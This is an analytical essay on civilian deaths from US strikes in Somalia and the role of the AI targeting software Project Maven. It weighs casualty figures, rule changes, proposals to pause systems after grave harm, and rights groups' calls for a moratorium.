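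General Stephen Townsend, who later led US Africa Command, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims were "often unsupported by fact", as quoted in Somaliland Current. Local reports can be wrong, which is why Airwars grades them. But Africa Command has also been wrong. It denied for a year that a strike on 1 April 2018 had killed civilians, then admitted that it had, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*.

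More recently the command examined reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near the town of Jamaame in November 2025. It found too little evidence to conclude that American forces were more likely than not responsible, and did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses (UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*). Ground fighting had also taken place in the area, so the doubt may be genuine. "More likely than not" is a sensible standard for assigning blame, but it is too strict for an audit, where a good reason to look at the file again is enough.

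### Inquiries that change the procedure

A US drone strike in April 2018 killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. They had accepted a lift in a pickup truck that a US task force was watching. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the Americans mistook the woman and child for one adult man. Pentagon investigators described confusion and inexperience among the staff but concluded that they had followed standard procedures.

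That conclusion may be fair to the staff, but it suggests that the procedures failed. Investigators who check only whether people followed the rules can't discover that the rules don't work. They should also ask what would have revealed the mistake and whether other files contain the same fault.

The answers then have to reach the people doing the reviews. After a strike on a misidentified building, the headquarters would correct the record, search its other lists for targets from the same source, and turn the case into a planted test. A few months later, an inspector could run that test to see whether reviewers now catch the error. The findings don't have to be published, but staff can't learn from them if they stay with a handful of officers, as the findings on Minab largely have.

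### Somalia after Maven arrived

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, is the only public attempt to measure how civilian harm changed when Maven reached a battlefield. It compares the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived at a US base in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The news site Bot Mutiny summarises the figures in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike below are calculated from them.

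| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

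A tool for finding targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but the US government also changed its rules at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept (2020)). The government also moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower-ranking commanders (Oladipo (2026), *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab without showing a threat to the United States, and needed less vetting by other agencies. Someone with experience of the campaign said there was "almost no quality control" on vetting (The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother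 and her daughter*).

Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI. Their effects are hard to separate from Maven's because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes some 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Splitting that period at March 2017 would help separate them. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by autumn 2017, the rule change would be the more likely cause.

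Knowing which strikes used Maven would help even more, but the Pentagon rarely discloses that. Manson's book reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. These figures aren't specific to Somalia, and the developers had trained the models on footage from that country. If the software did perform that badly, operators may have ignored it.

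Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says isolating AI's role is nearly impossible. Still, the figures contain no evidence that Maven made strikes safer for civilians. Palantir's spokesperson replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but readers can't check that claim without records the Pentagon doesn't release.

### Pausing a system after grave harm

In Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes pausing comparable missions after grave civilian harm. He borrows from software engineering, where a team with an "error budget" stops releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level. Credible evidence of the harm would be enough to trigger the pause, and the government would have to explain the AI system's role publicly. Hudson also cites Red Cross advice to retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or lawfulness.

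The trigger for the pause would be hard to set. If the military had to confirm the harm first, the pause would have come a year after the April 2018 strike. If any credible outside report were enough, there would be more than one pause a month, going by the Somalia figures. A workable trigger might be a report of ten deaths, or of any hit on a school or hospital, with someone outside the command judging whether the report is credible.

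Commanders would have serious objections to pausing the software. Their staff may no longer know how to plan a campaign without it, so a pause could leave troops without support. An enemy could try to trigger a pause by faking evidence or by moving civilians next to a target. A pause might also fail to fix the fault. After Minab, switching Maven off would have left the false record in the database. Switching it off now would also disable the functions that Palantir added to find such records.

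A narrower pause would address much of this. Central Command could have paused strikes on every fixed target that relied on an old record and kept using Maven to track launchers. If investigators couldn't find the fault within, say, two weeks, the pause would extend to the whole system. Staff would need regular practice working without Maven, which they need anyway in case of a cyberattack. Someone could still fabricate evidence, but a false report would then delay strikes on some buildings rather than the whole campaign.

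### Calls for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch thinks that withdrawing a system after it fails is too late, because the people it harmed were in effect part of the test. Its moratorium would therefore come first, and would last until governments meet several conditions. Systems must not use unreliable or unlawfully collected data. They must also be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. People must keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale their minds can handle.

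A wider coalition that includes Amnesty International and Access Now called in June 2026 for states to halt the use of AI in military targeting and disclose how they use it now. The groups don't believe technical safeguards can make these systems safe in present conditions, because human approval becomes a formality when targets arrive too quickly (CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*). They also want technology companies to stop selling or servicing such systems and refuse contracts with agencies that violate international law (JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026)).

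The military objection to giving up AI targeting software is that an adversary may keep using it. Checking whether an adversary had stopped would be very hard, since the software can run on ordinary computers and an army could deny using it. A force that gave it up alone might lose more of its own people, and might fall back on slower methods that have also killed civilians by mistake, as in Belgrade. This objection is strongest for defence against an attack already under way and weaker for planned strikes on buildings.

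The conditions also lack a pass mark. Human Rights Watch argues that tests can give only a partial picture of how AI systems behave, so a government could never be sure it had shown enough, and the moratorium might become permanent. Planted tests could provide a pass mark for the human review. For example, a headquarters could be allowed to use AI recommendations for high-consequence strikes only after its reviewers had passed 100 tests without a miss, and lose that permission if later results were worse.

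The two proposals could also differ on software used to find reasons not to strike. Human Rights Watch would ban AI "as the basis for targeting decisions", which arguably would allow a program that can only remove targets from a list. A halt to all AI in targeting would seem to ban that program too, which could leave civilians less protected.

No treaty is close to settling any of this. In November 2026, governments at a United Nations weapons conference were considering whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. But Bot Mutiny notes that a treaty limited to those weapons wouldn't apply to Maven.
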